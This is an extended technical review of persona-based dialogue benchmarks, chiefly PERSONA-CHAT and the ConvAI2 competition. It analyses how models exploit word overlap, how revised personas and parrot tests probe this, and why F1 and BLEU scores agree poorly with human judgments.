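In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also ran this word matcher in the other direction. They gave it everything a person had said in a conversation with one of their models, and it had to pick out the persona that person had been playing from among 100 wrong ones. Its error rate was 5.7%, where guessing gives about 50%. So the words a person uses over a whole conversation are almost enough to identify their persona.

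This does not prove that the models with learned embeddings used the same cue, because they could have found the same replies through meaning, so the argument for them has to be indirect. If each persona sentence contributes equally to the gain, a model that relied on meaning should keep at least 40% of its gain, since 11 of the 27 published revisions roughly kept their meaning. It should keep more than that, because a revision such as "Reptiles make good pets" still suggests a turtle. Starspace and the two memory networks kept between 1% and 19% of their gains.

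That comparison slightly underrates the three models, because the extra text of a persona also lowers their scores. Giving them the speaker's own persona instead of the partner's raised their scores by 21 or 22 points with the original personas and by about 6 with the revised ones. About 28% of the advantage therefore remained, and some of that must come from leftover word overlap. This is still less than the revised personas should have allowed, but the shortfall is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

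In the later paper *Partner Matters!*, one of the BERT models kept more than half of its persona gain on the same revised personas. The revised personas therefore still contained useful information, and the 2018 models had failed to use much of it.

The models of 2018 probably relied heavily on shared words, but they may also have used meaning. A model that uses both will score lower when the shared words are removed, and we can't tell from the drop alone how much each contributed.

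### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct improvement would be a set of strict paraphrases that keep every detail and change only the wording. The main difficulty is names such as Timothy or Ohio, which have no synonyms. Rewriters could leave names unchanged, and researchers could separately score the turns whose replies repeat a name.

It would also help to have personas that keep most of the words but change the meaning, such as "I gave away my turtle named Timothy". A word matcher would treat this almost the same as the original sentence, even though a reader would no longer expect the speaker to spend the evening watching television with the turtle.

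The benchmark also needs a human score. People could rank the same 20 replies with no persona, with the original persona and with the revised one. Their retained gain would show how much useful information the rewriting left. Suppose, for illustration, that they scored 50%, 90% and 80%. Their retained gain would be 75%, and Profile Memory's 19% would be about a quarter of that. With 400 turns in each condition, chance would typically shift each score by 2.5 points or less, so the study would not have to be large.

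There seems to be no published score of this kind for revised personas. People scored 95% at recognizing a human partner's persona, but that result isn't comparable because they chose between two personas after a whole conversation, which is a much easier task. People would probably score below 100% even with the original personas. In the study by Yavuz and colleagues, raters gave the real human replies an average of 4.4 out of 5 for appropriateness, so the reply that counts as correct is not always obviously good.

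Finally, researchers could split the existing scores by word overlap, which needs no new personas. They would calculate the persona gain separately for turns where the correct reply shares a content word with the original persona and turns where it doesn't. In the second group, a model that only matches words should gain almost nothing, while a model that uses meaning should still gain on replies like the accountant's remark about numbers.

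Many replies that share no word with the persona are greetings or small talk, as Zhao and colleagues note, and no persona would help a model find those. For the split to be informative, raters would first have to mark which replies draw on the persona, as they did for Yavuz and colleagues. Otherwise, even a model that interprets personas perfectly could show only a small gain on the replies without a shared word, because many of them don't depend on the persona.

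## Training on rewritten personas: the 2018 and 2019 experiments

Training on conversations that repeat many persona words rewards a model for matching words, so training with revised personas might produce a better model. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues trained Starspace and Profile Memory once with the original personas and once with the revised ones, then tested each version with both. Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a stronger model in 2019. Training with revised personas improved the 2018 models on both tests, but it improved the 2019 model only on the test with revised personas.

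### The 2018 swap

The table gives hits@1 for the four combinations. Without a persona, both models scored 31.8%.

| Model | Personas in training | Tested with original | Tested with revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starspace | Original | 48.1% | 29.5% |
| Starspace | Revised | 49.1% | 32.2% |
| Profile Memory | Original | 47.3% | 30.2% |
| Profile Memory | Revised | 50.9% | 35.4% |

Models usually do best on test data that resemble their training data, so training on revised personas should help when testing on revised personas. More surprisingly, Profile Memory also gained 3.6 points with original personas, even though that version was not trained on them.

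The models trained on original personas did worse with a revised persona than with none, by 2.3 points for Starspace and 1.6 for Profile Memory. They had learned to score a reply higher when it shared words with the persona, and a revised persona can share words with a wrong reply, as in the example of the autumn lover and the football fan. The extra text probably did some harm too. The retained gain was −14% for Starspace and −10% for Profile Memory, compared with 2% and 19% after training on revised personas.

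### How DIM compares a persona with a reply

Profile Memory uses the conversation to determine which persona sentences are relevant, and mixes them into its query before comparing the query with any candidate reply. Gu and colleagues saw this as a weakness because it doesn't account for how the persona relates to each candidate. Their dually interactive matching network (DIM) compares each candidate with the conversation and, separately, with the persona, then combines the results.

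DIM represents each word by 550 numbers: 300 from embeddings learned on general text, 100 from embeddings learned on the PERSONA-CHAT training data, and 150 from the word's spelling. An LSTM then reads each sentence in both directions and adjusts these numbers to reflect the surrounding words, producing a vector pⱼ for each persona word and rₖ for each reply word.

For every reply word, DIM builds a mixture of the persona words that match it best:

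r̃ₖ = Σⱼ aⱼₖpⱼ, with aⱼₖ = e^(pⱼ·rₖ) / Σᵢ e^(pᵢ·rₖ).

Here pⱼ·rₖ is the dot product, the sum of the products of the numbers at each position. Suppose a reply contains "beach", the persona consists only of "love the seashore", and the dot products of "beach" with "love", "the" and "seashore" are 1, 0 and 4. The exponentials are 2.7, 1 and 54.6, so "seashore" gets 94% of the weight. Unlike the cosines in Profile Memory, dot products have no upper limit, so DIM can put almost all the weight on a single word.

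DIM then compares rₖ with its mixture r̃ₖ by subtracting one from the other and multiplying them position by position. It does the same in the other direction, finding the best match in the reply for each persona word. Further layers condense these comparisons into one vector for each persona sentence, then combine the vectors into a score.

If the persona contains "beach" itself, the mixture will be so close to the reply word that the difference is near zero. With "seashore" the difference is larger, and training determines how large a difference still counts as a match. The same mechanism can therefore match repeated words or related ones. Gu and colleagues illustrate DIM's attention with a reply containing "dogs", where the model gave large weights to the persona sentence "I love animals and have two dogs." That sentence has both a repeated word and a related one, so we can't tell from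 the example which kind of match mattered more.

### The 2019 swap

Without a persona, the underlying network (IMN) scored 63.8%, twice as much as Starspace or Profile Memory. DIM's scores with personas were:

| Personas in training | Tested with original | Tested with revised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.8% | 66.3% |
| Revised | 77.6% | 70.7% |

Training DIM on revised personas instead of originals raised its score by 4.4 points when it was tested with revised personas and lowered it by 1.2 points when it was tested with original ones. Unlike the 2018 models, DIM benefited from revised personas even when trained on originals, scoring 2.5 points higher than with no persona. Training on revised personas increased that gain to 6.9 points.

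Gu and colleagues noted that the model trained on revised personas lost less performance when tested on the other kind of persona than the model trained on originals did. They concluded that revised personas give DIM "a better generalization ability". But original personas are easier to use whichever kind a model trained on. The model trained on revised personas scored 6.9 points higher with originals, which it had not seen in training, than with revised ones. Identical words start with identical embeddings, so a model that has learned to match similar words will also match repeated ones. Moving from revised to original personas therefore requires little generalization.

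The same paper has better evidence that the model's design matters. Gu and colleagues also built two versions of IMN that, like Profile Memory, add the persona to the conversation before scoring a reply. With revised personas, these scored 63.8% and 64.0%, practically the same as with no persona. They were presumably trained on revised personas, since the DIM scores in the same table come from training and testing on the same type of persona. If so, training on revised personas taught them almost nothing about using a persona.

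### Mixed scores in later tables

Anyone comparing models across papers should check which training personas lie behind each number. The main table of Zhang and colleagues gives only scores from revised training for the learned ranking models. The 2019 paper by Gu and colleagues, and later *Partner Matters!* by Gu and colleagues, list these 2018 scores:

| Model | Original persona | Revised persona |
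|---|---|---|
| Starspace | 48.1% | 32.2% |
| Profile Memory | 47.3% | 35.4% |
| Key-value Profile Memory | 51.1% | 35.1% |

For Starspace and Profile Memory, the two columns report scores from separately trained models, each tested on the kind of persona it was trained on. This is a reasonable convention, but the difference between the columns does not measure how a single model's score changes when its persona changes. For Profile Memory, that difference is 11.9 points, whereas the drop was 17.1 points for the model trained on original personas and 15.5 for the one trained on revised personas.

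The key-value model is an exception to the convention because Zhang and colleagues report it only with training on revised personas. In the later tables, it beats Profile Memory by 3.8 points with original personas, but the difference was 0.2 when both models were trained on revised personas.

The two scores usually reported for DIM, 78.8% and 70.7%, also come from separate training runs. The 8.1-point difference between them is smaller than the 12.5 points lost by the model trained on original personas, but larger than the 6.9 points lost by the model trained on rewritten ones.

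### Which changes are larger than chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty of such comparisons. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score (the amount by which chance typically shifts it) is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The standard error of a difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

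Gu and colleagues tested on 7,512 turns. The 2018 test set has 15,024 messages, exactly twice as many, so it probably yields the same turns, with the model playing one of the two speakers. For DIM with original personas, the two standard errors are 0.47 and 0.48 points, and the standard error of the difference is 0.67. The table gives these standard errors for every change that resulted from training on revised personas.

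| Model | Test persona | Change in hits@1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starspace | Original | +1.0 | 0.8 |
| Starspace | Revised | +2.7 | 0.8 |
| Profile Memory | Original | +3.6 | 0.8 |
| Profile Memory | Revised | +5.2 | 0.8 |
| DIM | Original | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| DIM | Revised | +4.4 | 0.8 |

A change of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. Both of Profile Memory's gains and DIM's gain with revised personas are well beyond that, but Starspace's one-point gain and DIM's 1.2-point loss are not. The 95% interval for DIM's loss runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.1, so the two studies' apparently conflicting results for original personas may be partly due to chance.

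Both versions of a model were tested on the same turns, but these standard errors are calculated as if the turns were different. Some turns are easy or hard for both versions, which makes the comparison more precise than the standard errors suggest. If the two versions' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for DIM's loss would fall to about 0.5 points, and the loss would look like more than chance. The actual correlation is unknown because neither paper reports results for individual turns.

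However, the turns are not independent. About eight come from each of the 968 test dialogues, and the dialogues share only 100 personas, so one awkward persona can lower the score on dozens of turns. Miller found that standard errors that account for such grouping were 1.1 to 3 times as large as ordinary ones, depending on the benchmark. If the standard errors in the table doubled, Profile Memory's gains and DIM's gain would still exceed two standard errors, but Starspace's gain with revised personas would not.

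None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the pretrained model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. On test sentences like those in training, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Scores varied far more on sentences designed to defeat word matching. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first ("the doctor visited the lawyer", "the lawyer visited the doctor"), scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

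The swap experiments also test models on text unlike their training data, and they report a single score for each condition. Revised personas are a much milder test than those sentences, and Lee and colleagues saw little variation between runs when they trained a later model on PERSONA-CHAT. Still, repeating the 2018 and 2019 experiments a few times would have made their results more convincing.

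### Did revised training teach the models meaning?

Zhang and colleagues wrote that training on revised personas helps, "likely" because it forces a model to learn the "semantic similarity of differing phrases" and not just word overlap. In the appendix they gave the same explanation with "perhaps". They did not measure what the models had learned.

The idea is plausible, because Starspace and Profile Memory learn nothing from a comparison when repeated words already put the correct response ahead by the full margin. Revised personas make many such comparisons harder, so there are more chances for training to move "seashore" closer to "beach". Better links between related words could also help with original personas, since people do not always repeat the persona's words.

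But "forces" is too strong, because a program can still rely on a shortcut unless the training data makes it useless. *Style or Content?* (2026) shows this with programs that identify the style of a text. The study varied how much content the texts in different styles shared. When they shared none in training, a program could identify the style from the content. It scored 94.9% on similar test texts but only 55.3% when the styles shared all their content. A program trained with fully shared content could learn only from the style, and it scored 85% to 88% at every level of overlap in the test texts.

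If the persona becomes hard to use, a dialogue model can instead choose replies by the conversation alone, as the two versions of IMN that added the persona to the conversation seem to have done. A model might also have improved for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

A model trained on original personas may learn to rely too heavily on any persona, while one trained on revised personas may learn to rely on them less. This would explain why the 2018 models trained on originals did worse with a revised persona than with none. In the simplest case, a model trained on revised personas would ignore them altogether and score 31.8%. That score would account for 2.3 of the 2.7 points that Starspace gained from training on revised personas, but only 1.6 of Profile Memory's 5.2.

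The tests with the conversation partner's persona are a second check. That persona is mostly irrelevant, so a model should do better by relying on it less. All scores below are for revised personas at test time.

| Model | Personas in training | Speaker's own persona | Partner's persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starspace | Original | 29.5% | 23.5% | 6.0 |
| Starspace | Revised | 32.2% | 26.1% | 6.1 |
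| Profile Memory | Original | 30.2% | 26.7% | 3.5 |
| Profile Memory | Revised | 35.4% | 29.4% | 6.0 |

Revised training helped Starspace as much with the partner's persona as with the speaker's own. Its ability to benefit from the right persona did not change, so it seems to have learned only to suffer less from persona text in general. About half of Profile Memory's improvement was of this kind. The other half, 2.5 points, came from making better use of the speaker's own persona, which greater caution doesn't explain. This is the best evidence in the 2018 paper for learned meaning, although 2.5 points is only a little over twice the standard error of such a comparison. (The paper also leaves unclear whether the models tested with partner personas had trained with them.)

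Lee and colleagues later measured reliance on the persona more directly. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with personas, then tested it without them. It scored 68.2% after training on original personas and 70.4% after training on revised ones, compared with 72.4% for a model trained without personas. Training with original personas had evidently made the model more dependent on them and worse at choosing a reply from the conversation alone.

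Caution explains DIM's improvement less easily. Even when trained on original personas, DIM scored 2.5 points higher with a revised persona than without one, so ignoring the persona would have lowered its score. Giving the persona somewhat less weight might still have helped.

Training on revised personas may help a model on revised test personas because the two share a style. The model has had practice with words like "physician" and with sentences that hint at a trait instead of stating it. This explanation predicts a gain when the model is tested with revised personas and a loss with originals, which is the pattern DIM showed. It does not explain why Profile Memory improved with original personas. For DIM, the effects of style and meaning are hard to separate, because learning to link "physician" with a remark about the hospital involves learning both the vocabulary of revised personas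 and the meaning of the word.

Regularization is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too narrowly. Revised personas may have this effect because they are a less reliable guide to the reply, much as deliberately added noise would be. This should produce a general improvement, and the 2018 models showed one. Zhang and colleagues tested Starspace and Profile Memory with the speaker's persona, the partner's and both together, each in its original and revised form. Training on revised personas raised all 12 scores, by 0.3 to 6.5 points.

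Regularization doesn't predict DIM's loss with original personas, if that loss is real. But DIM may have had less to gain from further regularization, because Gu and colleagues already kept its word embeddings fixed during training and used dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network at each step to prevent it from depending on a few features. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* also names regularization, along with pretraining, as a likely reason the best competitors did well with revised personas.

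Starspace's results can be explained without assuming that the model learned meaning. Profile Memory and DIM probably learned some meaning, but the experiments cannot separate this from the effect of training on the revised style.

### Training sets that would decide the matter

The explanations predict different results for some training sets that neither study tried, such as one that pairs each speaker with someone else's revised persona. A model trained on it would adapt to the revised style and learn to rely less on personas, but it could not learn which traits go with which replies. If it then did as well with correct revised personas as a normally trained model, learning those links would have contributed nothing to the normal model's performance.

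Another training set would keep the original personas and delete only the words that recur in the correct reply. This would remove the word cue without introducing the revised style. A model that learned meaning from this data should also do better on revised personas. It would not improve on them if the benefit of training on revised personas came from practice with their style. Using several degrees of deletion, as *Style or Content?* did with overlap, would make the result clearer.

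Researchers could also have new writers rewrite the test personas in a different style, perhaps as short third-person biographies. A model's knowledge of meaning should carry over to the new versions, unlike its familiarity with the 2018 workers' style.

The amount of revised training data a model needs would also be informative. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that had failed a difficult test and trained them a little more on examples from that test. One test made sentence pairs harder by adding "and true is true" to the second sentence. For one model, 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap without harming its ordinary score. The model can hardly have learned much about language from so few examples, so the failure had more to do with what its training data lacked. If 100 revised personas were enough to produce DIM's 4.4 points, the model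 probably adjusted how much weight it gives the persona, since so few examples could not teach it thousands of links between words.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model can improve its score by learning a new shortcut. On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model but substantially lowered its ordinary score. Three simple rules were enough to get more than 80% of the numerical test right. For example, when the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", the answer was "neutral" 95% of the time. Revised personas could have similar regularities, since the same group of workers wrote them for both training and testing.

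### PAWS: training on misleading overlap

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports a comparable training experiment on paraphrases. It started from Quora Question Pairs, a collection of 400,000 pairs of questions in which the task is to recognize which pairs have the same meaning. Only about 1,000 of the pairs consist of exactly the same words, and 80% of these have the same meaning. Training on the collection therefore does little to make a model use word order.

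The researchers generated new sentence pairs by swapping words within a sentence, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. They then trained models on the Quora pairs, with and without 11,988 of the new pairs, and tested them on 677 other new pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of their six models. DecAtt matches words between the sentences but ignores their order, while DIIN and BERT can use both word matches and word order.

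| Model | Quora pairs only | New pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| DecAtt | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Of the new pairs, 31.3% are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "yes" would score about 31% and one that always answers "no" about 69%. Before the extra training, every model in the table scored close to 31%. DecAtt gained 34 points but was still slightly below 69%, so its gain could have come largely from answering "no" more often. After the training, BERT and DIIN scored about 15 points higher than a program that always answers "no".

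Zhang, Baldridge and He also report how well each model ranks paraphrases above other pairs, a score that a model cannot raise by answering "no" to every pair. A random ranking would score about 31 out of 100. BERT's score rose from 35.1 to 83.1, and the bag of words' score rose from 27.1 to 27.3. BERT therefore learned to use word order, and its score on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5%. The bag of words learned almost nothing, although this version also records pairs of neighboring words. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of context from more distant words.

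The models' learning carried over only partly to other text. On sentence pairs from Wikipedia, DIIN's ranking score was 46.0 after training on ordinary Quora pairs and 70.5 after adding the new Quora pairs. With new Wikipedia pairs instead, it reached 92.9. The new Quora pairs thus produced about half the improvement that the new Wikipedia pairs did. Some of the difference may be due to the Wikipedia training set, which was four times as large.

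The new training pairs in *PAWS* make word overlap misleading, so a model that keeps relying on it gets many examples wrong. Revised personas mostly just remove the overlap, so a model trained on them can keep treating a repeated word as good evidence and seldom be corrected. DIM's results fit this explanation. After training on revised personas, it still gained 13.8 points from original personas, almost as much as the 15.0 it gained after training on originals. A closer equivalent to *PAWS* in dialogue would be to train with wrong replies that repeat words from the conversation, as some later researchers did.

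## The ConvAI2 competition: rewritten personas, parroting and word-overlap scores

The 2018 ConvAI2 competition produced a much wider range of models for the PERSONA-CHAT task. Several of the dataset's creators helped organize it, and 23 teams entered. The organizers tested whether the leading models relied on shared words by giving them revised personas and by adding a misleading wrong reply to the candidates. They also found that a meaningless string of common words could beat every entrant on one of the competition's scores.

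### How the competition worked

PERSONA-CHAT's test set was already public, so the organizers collected a hidden one with 100 new personas, 1,015 dialogues and 6,634 turns. Teams could submit their code at most once a month, and the organizers ran it. According to ParlAI's *ConvAI2 Competition for NIPS 2018*, the training data now included turns from both speakers' points of view, and the leaderboard used the original personas.

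The automatic scores were perplexity, hits@1 and F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's reply and the human reply. Teams could choose which scores to compete on, and a team's place depended on its best rank in any of them. The top seven teams qualified for a round with human judges, but one withdrew. Paid workers held 100 short conversations with each model. They rated how much they enjoyed each conversation on a scale of 1 to 4, then guessed which of two personas the model was using.

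| System | Hits@1 | F1 | Enjoyment (1–4) | Persona recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 17.1% | 17.8 | 3.11 | 90% |
| Hugging Face | 80.7% | 19.5 | 2.68 | 98% |
| Little Baby | 64.8% | – | 2.44 | 79% |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 13.8% | 16.9 | 2.33 | 93% |
| Happy Minions | – | 16.0 | 1.92 | 46% |
| ADAPT Centre | – | 18.4 | 1.60 | 93% |
| Key-value baseline | 55.2% | 11.9 | 2.44 | 76% |
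| Human | – | – | 3.48 | 96% |

Hugging Face won the automatic round with the best result on all three scores, but Lost in Conversation won the grand prize because the judges enjoyed talking to it most. Volunteers also chatted with the models and rated them through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the model 5 out of 5. The organizers discarded the volunteers' ratings because so many of the conversations were senseless or offensive.

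### The revised-persona test

The organizers retested four of the finalists and the key-value baseline with revised personas. They published the scores as a bar chart without numbers, but *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* describes the order. Hugging Face came first with Little Baby close behind, and the baseline did far worse than before.

With the original personas, Hugging Face led Little Baby by 15.9 points. If Little Baby was close behind with the revised personas, Hugging Face must have lost more points from the rewriting, even though it was the best model on the revised personas. Some of its earlier lead may have come from matching words, or from details that the revised personas left out.

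The organizers partly credited pretraining, but they don't mention any in their summary of Little Baby. They describe a matching network that the team trained with extra data made by translation. Translating a sentence into another language and back is a common way to paraphrase it. If the team did this, their model was trained on different wordings of the same message.

*You Impress Me* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports scores for two of the systems on the competition's public validation data. The key-value baseline scored 54.8% with original personas and 38.1% with revised ones, a drop of 16.7 points, which is close to the 16.0-point gap between the key-value model's two scores in the 2018 paper. Lost in Conversation fell only from 17.3% to 16.2%. However, it ranked replies poorly even with original personas, so its score had little room to fall, and its team had trained it on both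 kinds of persona. The small drop therefore doesn't show that it was better at using meaning.

Showing that models still gained from the persona would require their scores without one. The organizers had prepared a version of the data without personas and encouraged teams to use it to check whether their models benefited from the persona, but they did not report such scores for the finalists.

The chart may also compare scores from different dialogues. A later version of *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* labels the revised scores "revised p-chat test", which could mean the older, public PERSONA-CHAT test set. Any effect of this is probably small compared with the baseline's drop, since changing the dialogues made little difference to Hugging Face's hits@1, which was 82.1% on the public validation data and 80.7% on the hidden test.

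### The parrot test

For the other check, the organizers added the partner's last message to the list of candidate replies. People almost never reply by repeating a message word for word, so the extra candidate should hardly affect a good model's score.

A word matcher will nearly always choose it, because the conversation already contains every word of the partner's last message. Suppose that message has m different content words, and the persona and conversation together have n. If the vectors record only which words are present, the cosine for the copied message is

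m/√(m × n) = √(m/n).

A real reply with r content words, k of which occur in the persona or conversation, scores k/√(r × n), so it scores higher than the copy only if k is greater than √(m × r). If the reply and the message have the same number of content words, the reply can't score higher, and it scores the same only if all its content words occur in the persona or conversation.

In the dialogue about Game of Thrones, one speaker asks "Nice! How old are your children?" and the other answers "I have four that range in age from 10 to 21. You?" The question has three content words (nice, old, children), and the question and the answering speaker's persona together have 15. Copying the question as the reply gets a cosine of √(3/15), or 0.45. The real answer shares only "four" with the persona and gets 1/√75, or 0.12.

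Most of the models did worse with the extra candidate. Hugging Face's model was the most resistant, but its score also fell. The organizers concluded that the models probably rely too much on words shared with the last message.

They also pointed out why the right behavior is hard to learn. Replies usually share words with the message they answer, so more overlap generally makes a candidate more plausible, but a candidate that overlaps completely is almost certainly wrong. A model that scores candidates by their similarity to the conversation cannot represent this exception, because greater similarity always raises the score.

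Ordinary training doesn't correct the problem either. In *TransferTransfo*, the paper on Hugging Face's entry, Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) write that they trained the model to tell the real reply from two to six randomly chosen ones. A random reply from another dialogue is almost never a copy of the partner's last message, so the model got almost no training in rejecting copies. It may have been more resistant to them because it reads the conversation and the candidate reply as one text, which allows more complex comparisons than a single similarity score.

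The parrot test is weaker evidence of word matching than the organizers suggest. A copied message has the same meaning as the original as well as the same words, so a model that compared only meanings would choose it too. Failing the test shows that a model picks replies for their similarity to the message rather than their suitability, but not whether that similarity is in words or meaning. Passing also proves little, since a one-line rule that rejects exact copies would be enough. Later researchers made harder tests with wrong replies that share words with the conversation without copying it.

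### How a meaningless answer won on F1

Hits@1 can be too high because a model exploits shared words. F1 has a more basic problem, because shared words are all it measures. It compares the reply a model writes with the one the human speaker gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the fraction of the model's words that occur in the human reply, and recall is the fraction of the human's words that occur in the model's reply. If the two replies have a and b words and share s of them, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, simplifies to 2s/(a + b). The competition multiplied the result by 100.

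During the competition, the organizers made a fixed answer, "i am you to do and your is like", by picking several frequent words from the training data. They found that always giving this answer scored an F1 of 19.6 on the hidden test set, while Hugging Face, the best entrant, scored 19.5. On the validation data, the fixed answer scored 20.5 and Hugging Face 19.1.

In the printed Game of Thrones dialogue, for example, the fixed answer has nine words, and most replies contain at least one or two of them.

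| Human reply | Words shared with the fixed answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "I am good thank you, how are you." | i, am, you | 35.3 |
| "I have four that range in age from 10 to 21. You?" | i, to, you | 28.6 |
| "No, I do not have much time for TV." | i, do | 22.2 |
| "And Cheetos at the moment!" | and | 14.3 |

The fixed answer averages 19.2 over the 12 messages in the dialogue, very near its score on the whole test set. Its length also helps, because a longer string would match more words but lower the precision, while a shorter one would lower the recall.

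A sensible reply can easily score lower than the fixed answer. If a model answered the question about the children's ages with "My oldest just started college" (an invented reply), its F1 would be 0 because it shares no word with what the human speaker said, while the fixed answer gets 28.6. There are many good ways to answer, and a model has little chance of predicting that this speaker will mention "range" or "popcorn". Each specific word it includes will probably lower its precision, whereas "i" and "you" are likely to match.

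Wolf and colleagues describe the competition's F1 as covering only content words, but the organizers define it over all words. The organizers must be right, because the fixed answer consists almost entirely of common words and would have scored close to zero if only content words counted.

The human ratings give another reason to distrust F1. ADAPT Centre had the second-highest F1 in the competition and the lowest enjoyment rating. The key-value baseline had an F1 of only 11.9, but the judges rated it above three of the finalists. It replies with complete sentences that people wrote for other conversations, which are unlikely to use the same words as the human reply. Across the six systems with both scores, the correlation between F1 and enjoyment is about 0.05, although six is too few to establish much.

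### Copying the persona into the reply

The organizers often saw models repeat persona sentences almost word for word. They suggested this could make a persona easy to recognize but the conversation less engaging.

The first part is likely, because one recognizable phrase could be enough, as in the 2018 tests. Liu and colleagues used a word matcher to pick the right persona out of 32 for complete PERSONA-CHAT dialogues. It succeeded 67.5% of the time with original personas and 9.7% with revised ones, compared with 3.1% for guessing.

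A high recognition score doesn't show that a model used its persona sensibly. Judges recognized the persona of Mohd Shadab Alam's model 93% of the time. Yet in one conversation, it wrote "i don't read much, i am more into reading" and then said twice that it lived in the US and loved to read. The judge gave it 1 out of 4. The ADAPT Centre model, which produced sentences such as "i love scuba diving yesterday", had the same recognition rate.

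Hugging Face had the highest recognition score, 98%, compared with 96% for humans. With 100 conversations each, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. Wolf and colleagues had used a filter to block runs of words copied from the persona. They write that the competition's rules forbade such copying, although the rules the organizers published don't mention it. The filter would still have let through single words and reworded sentences.

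Wolf and colleagues also describe a trade-off in choosing replies. Their model wrote several possible replies and ranked them by combining a score for how probable the words were with a score for how much the reply looked like a real next message. Giving more weight to the second score kept the replies closer to the persona but made them less varied. The model had learned that score by telling real replies from random ones, a task in which words shared with the persona are a useful cue. The shortcut from the ranking test may therefore also have influenced what the model wrote.

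It is less clear whether copying made the conversations dull. Lost in Conversation, with a recognition score of 90%, was more enjoyable than Hugging Face, but the organizers found another likely reason for the difference. In its 100 conversations, Hugging Face's model began a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans. Humans were easy to recognize and the most enjoyable partners, so a recognizable persona doesn't have to be boring. A direct test would have compared the same model with and without a filter against copying.

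### Overlap scores in 2025 and 2026

The organizers recommended reconsidering F1 and noted that earlier research had found that word-overlap scores agree poorly with human judgment. Researchers still report such scores for persona dialogue, but often alongside other measures. The most common word-overlap score is BLEU, which measures how many of the words and short phrases in a model's reply also occur in the human reply.

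*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives an example in which the human reply is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year." A reply that only changes "Yes" to "No" contradicts it but still gets an F1 of 88.89, because eight of the nine words match. In another example, a fitting reply in different words gets 0.

They also tested LAPDOG, a system that supplements personas with short stories, against a model without the stories. LAPDOG had the higher F1 (18.06 against 17.23), but two people and two large language models gave it a lower average rating (2.43 out of 5 against 2.71), though the difference was not statistically significant. The human replies averaged 3.96.

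The two people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with each other, while F1's correlations with the four judges' ratings were between 0.09 and 0.19. The exact figures are uncertain because Zhang and Traum used only 20 dialogues and Traum was one of the human judges. But the judges did not know which system had written each reply, and the low correlations agree with the earlier findings.

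Some papers still make overlap their main result. In *HyPE*, Youn, Jang and Ko (2026) group persona sentences by category and evaluate this method mainly with BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. They call these "surface overlap metrics" and add ratings from the language model GPT-4o. The category-specific component raised BLEU-1, the single-word version of BLEU, by 0.89 to 1.32 points, and only the largest of the three gains was statistically significant.

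BLEU-1 has much the same weakness as F1. The full HyPE method scored 17.94 in one comparison. Repeating the fixed answer 12 times on the Game of Thrones dialogue produces 108 words, 21 of which match the human replies, giving a BLEU-1 of about 19.4. One dialogue is far too little for a fair comparison with HyPE, but the result suggests that papers should report the fixed answer's score next to their own.

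Word overlap can also be a poor goal for training. Liu and colleagues rewarded their model for a high F1 and called the result "far from satisfactory". *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) compared BLEU, F1 and a judge model as training rewards. The judge gave the best results on three benchmarks and beat BLEU by 31.9% on one of them. If a similar judge also did the final scoring, it would have favored the judge-trained model.

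Other researchers add a consistency score, which uses a separate model to compare each reply with the persona. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) gives the formula

C = Σᵢ NLI(pᵢ, r),

where NLI is 1 if the persona sentence pᵢ implies the reply r, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. This would catch the false "No" in the Disney World example if the persona mentioned the yearly trips. But every sentence implies itself, so a model can earn a point by copying a persona sentence, whatever its partner has just said.

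Human ratings of persona consistency can have the same problem. In *Score Before You Speak*, Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025) used BLEU and a consistency score, and had four people rate 100 samples. On their three-point scale for persona consistency, a reply that reflects the persona gets 3, and one that neither reflects nor contradicts it gets 2. A copied persona sentence would therefore score higher than a good reply about something else. The raters separately judged whether each reply fitted the conversation, so a badly timed copy could lose points there.

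## Pretrained models, 2018 to 2023: how far the gap closed

The ConvAI2 organizers partly credited pretraining for the best models' performance with revised personas, and later scores kept rising. The best hits@1 with revised personas rose from 35.4% in 2018 to 86.6% in 2023. For the best model, the gap between original and revised personas shrank from 15.5 points to 3.9. However, most of the rise in hits@1 came from better use of the conversation, which doesn't require a persona.

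### Pretraining on Reddit

Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018) wanted far more persona data than paid workers could write. For *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents*, they took 1.7 billion Reddit comments and built each user's persona from that user's own comments, keeping short sentences that contained "I" or "my". This gave them about 5 million personas and 700 million examples. They trained a model to pick the reply a user had really given, then trained it further on PERSONA-CHAT with revised personas.

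| Training data | Hits@1 with revised personas |
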